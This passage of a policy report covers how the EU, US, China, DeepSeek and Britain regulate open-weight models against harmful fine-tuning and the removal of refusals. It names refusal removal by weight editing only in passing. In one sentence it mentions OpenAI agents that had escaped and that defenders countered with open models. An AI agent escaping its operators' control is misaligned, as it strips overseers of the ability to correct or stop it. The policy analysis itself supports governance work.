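A well-funded attacker could exceed the one-third threshold. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, and a third of that, 700,000 chip-hours, would cost $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for its attacker. But the threshold is based on how much computing went into a change, and the most common way to remove refusals, editing the weights directly, involves no training.

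The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. In its *General FAQ*, it explains that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning will not bring a provider's obligations. That is reasonable for a hospital adapting a model to its medical notes. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would also cover the hospital's fine-tuning. Puri found a similar problem when he compared the computing needs of criminal campaigns and ordinary businesses.

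Modifiers who cross the threshold have limited duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy, all covering only the modification. But if the model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Someone who alters a model to commit fraud is unlikely to comply with these rules.

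### The open-source exemption

The original developer may also have fewer obligations if it publishes its model freely. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the licence has to let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions. Under the Act, the developer then doesn't have to supply technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

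A developer loses the exemption if its model carries systemic risk or if the developer makes money from the release. Charging commercial users under a second licence counts as making money. So does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data are used only for security.

The 8-billion-parameter model in the example was trained with about a fourteenth of the $10^{25}$ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer could qualify for the exemption from documentation duties. If it does, and a stranger then removes the model's refusals, the developer does not have to provide documentation and the stranger does not become a provider. Ordinary law still applies to whatever someone does with the copy, including fraud, but the police have to find the offender to enforce it.

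*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones are released with little oversight. The exemption largely creates this problem for small models, but not for the most powerful ones, because models with systemic risk can't use it. Exempting small models is justified only if they are not dangerous enough to matter, which has become harder to believe since they began to match the previous year's large models.

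### The United States since 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for a study of powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA collected 332 public comments for the study. In July 2024 it concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government gather evidence, monitor how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

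The order's definition allowed for harmful fine-tuning by including models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had supplied safeguards. But it also required at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA gave models with fewer than 10 billion as an example of what fell outside it. Small models were therefore part of the baseline for measuring marginal risk. NTIA had a practical reason to consider size, since large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests can be used against them. Such measures do not control a small model running on a laptop.

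NTIA acknowledged that evidence of danger might appear only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model. The Centre for Future Generations considers this a reason not to wait for clear evidence of harm. The case against waiting is stronger for open weights than for closed models, because a government that acts late can still have a closed model switched off, but not every copy of an open one.

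In June 2026, the US federal government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Anthropic could not instantly verify where its users were, so the order caused temporary shutdowns around the world. The government later eased the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos stayed restricted to selected American organisations. The order was blunt, but it worked because Anthropic ran the models itself.

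US states have passed their own AI laws. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that an attempt to override such laws through the annual defence bill failed in December 2025. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations, the same as Biden's order. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this threshold by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example used about 1/140 of the threshold amount.

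### What the companies' letter leaves open

More than 70 companies stressed in a July 2026 letter, quoted by CBS News, that open models help defenders. The benefit is real, as Hugging Face had used open models that summer against OpenAI's escaped agents. It is less clear whether defenders or attackers gain more overall, because a defender has to find and install repairs across a whole organisation, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

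A month before the letter, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was more worried about Chinese models. It sees their spread through open weights, compression and low prices as a risk to the United States, and wants the government to assess these models' absolute capabilities, not just how far behind they are. OpenAI has similarly warned that a series of small, acceptable releases can add up to a dangerous level.

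CNAS combines two concerns, dependence and misuse, that call for different remedies. Widespread use of Chinese models could give China's government leverage and bring its ideology, as well as security flaws, into foreign systems. Good American open models would help with dependence but not with misuse, because people can remove an American model's refusals as easily as a Chinese model's.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, pointed out that each country's releases can become an excuse for the other's. If dangerous models are going to exist anyway, a company can argue that it has no reason to hold back its own. This marginal-risk argument has the weakness that OpenAI warned about. Neither the companies' point about defenders nor a national restriction that leaves foreign weights available for download solves this problem.

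### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) counts 23 in AI. By ChinaTalk's account, companies would need a licence to export the weights or the private core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

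- It took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

According to The Straits Times, the parameter and ranking tests also require that the model was trained on "important data". Chinese law uses this term for data that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked.

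A small model could never meet the size condition and would be very unlikely to meet the compute condition. It might meet the ranking condition, though, by being among the most used models in the world or the cheapest to train. ChinaTalk warns that counting usage could bring in weaker models. It also notes that the draft does not name a ranking body and that existing ones often disagree.

The ministry's spokesperson justified the controls partly by the risk that non-state actors or malicious groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. ChinaTalk, however, places the controls on frontier models among those that seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property. The draft fits that reading, since it puts a duty on whoever sends the technology abroad but none on a foreigner who downloads a model and alters it.

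The draft is also less strict on open weights than headlines about a ban suggest. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and the government promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI. Deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, but access to some AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces would not, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The draft therefore distinguishes between providing access to AI services and handing over model weights. Whatever the motive behind it, this is the right distinction for addressing harmful fine-tuning.

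The public consultation ran until 15 November, but the requirement for exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately. The registration form included a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing open weights. It also notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final, which would increase the number of models whose weights can't be withdrawn.

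Some companies became more cautious instead. Ding and Anderson report that, after the proposal, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking ability and Alibaba decided to keep its flagship's weights private. The timing suggests a connection, though the companies had other reasons for caution, including reports of attacks that used Chinese models.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

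DeepSeek had been one of the firmest supporters of open release. According to Russian retellings quoted in Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026), its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that even the strongest models would be open. On 3 December the company published a summary of its systemic risk policy, which allows it to withhold weights.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek gives a model a separate tier in each area, so a model with mediocre general scores could still face strict conditions for one dangerous skill. The table combines the accounts in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. Red lines are the levels of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

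| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse red lines, reduce the risks, consider a staged release, and get committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a sufficient margin below the red lines, keep written records, and get committee approval |

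The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that customers could therefore use a model they cannot download. The company has not named any model it will withhold.

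This is a considerable change from a year earlier, when DeepSeek released its V3.2 model with documentation that did not mention safety tests. Hashim criticised the omission at the time but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private.

The top tier includes an absolute limit, which avoids the main weakness of judging each release only by what it adds. The bottom tier's definition has no such protection, because its standard rises with every better open model. A small model will nearly always be in the bottom tier, even if it makes it possible to do on a laptop what once needed a data centre.

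For every model it may publish, DeepSeek also promises to run tests without the safeguards that surround its online service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the tests as reflecting how other people could run the model, but they do so only partly, because the tested model keeps its trained refusals and many copies will lack them. OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss came much closer to what an attacker could do.

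The Centre for Future Generations proposed tiered release in 2025, with government safety institutes helping to set the thresholds and testing methods. DeepSeek sets its own thresholds and judges its own results. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that such promises will always be kept when they conflict with commercial interests. Outsiders would have trouble noticing a broken promise because the written records are internal.

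### Making the altered model itself illegal

Criminal offences can be defined by a model's purpose, without thresholds of compute or ability. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Commons passed in June 2025 and sent to the House of Lords, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence was five years in prison. The definition of a generator included programs and other electronic information made or adapted for creating such images, which is broad enough to cover an adapter of a few megabytes.

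Prosecutors could therefore act against someone for training or sharing such a model without proving that it produced a particular image. The models of identified victims that the Internet Watch Foundation found are among the clearest cases. Copies would still circulate, but anyone who kept one or passed it on would risk prison.

General image generators are harder to deal with, because they may be able to make illegal images without having been made or adapted for that purpose. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer reports that the model was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely. Testing for this ability also raises a legal problem, because a successful test creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations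 carry out such tests.

A similar offence for chatbots would be much harder to write. An adapter trained on images of an abused child has no legitimate use for the person who downloads it, but police and security researchers have reasons to use a chatbot that never refuses. A law against possessing such chatbots would need to exempt police and researchers, and prosecutors would often have to prove what the owner meant to do with a file that thousands of other people had downloaded.
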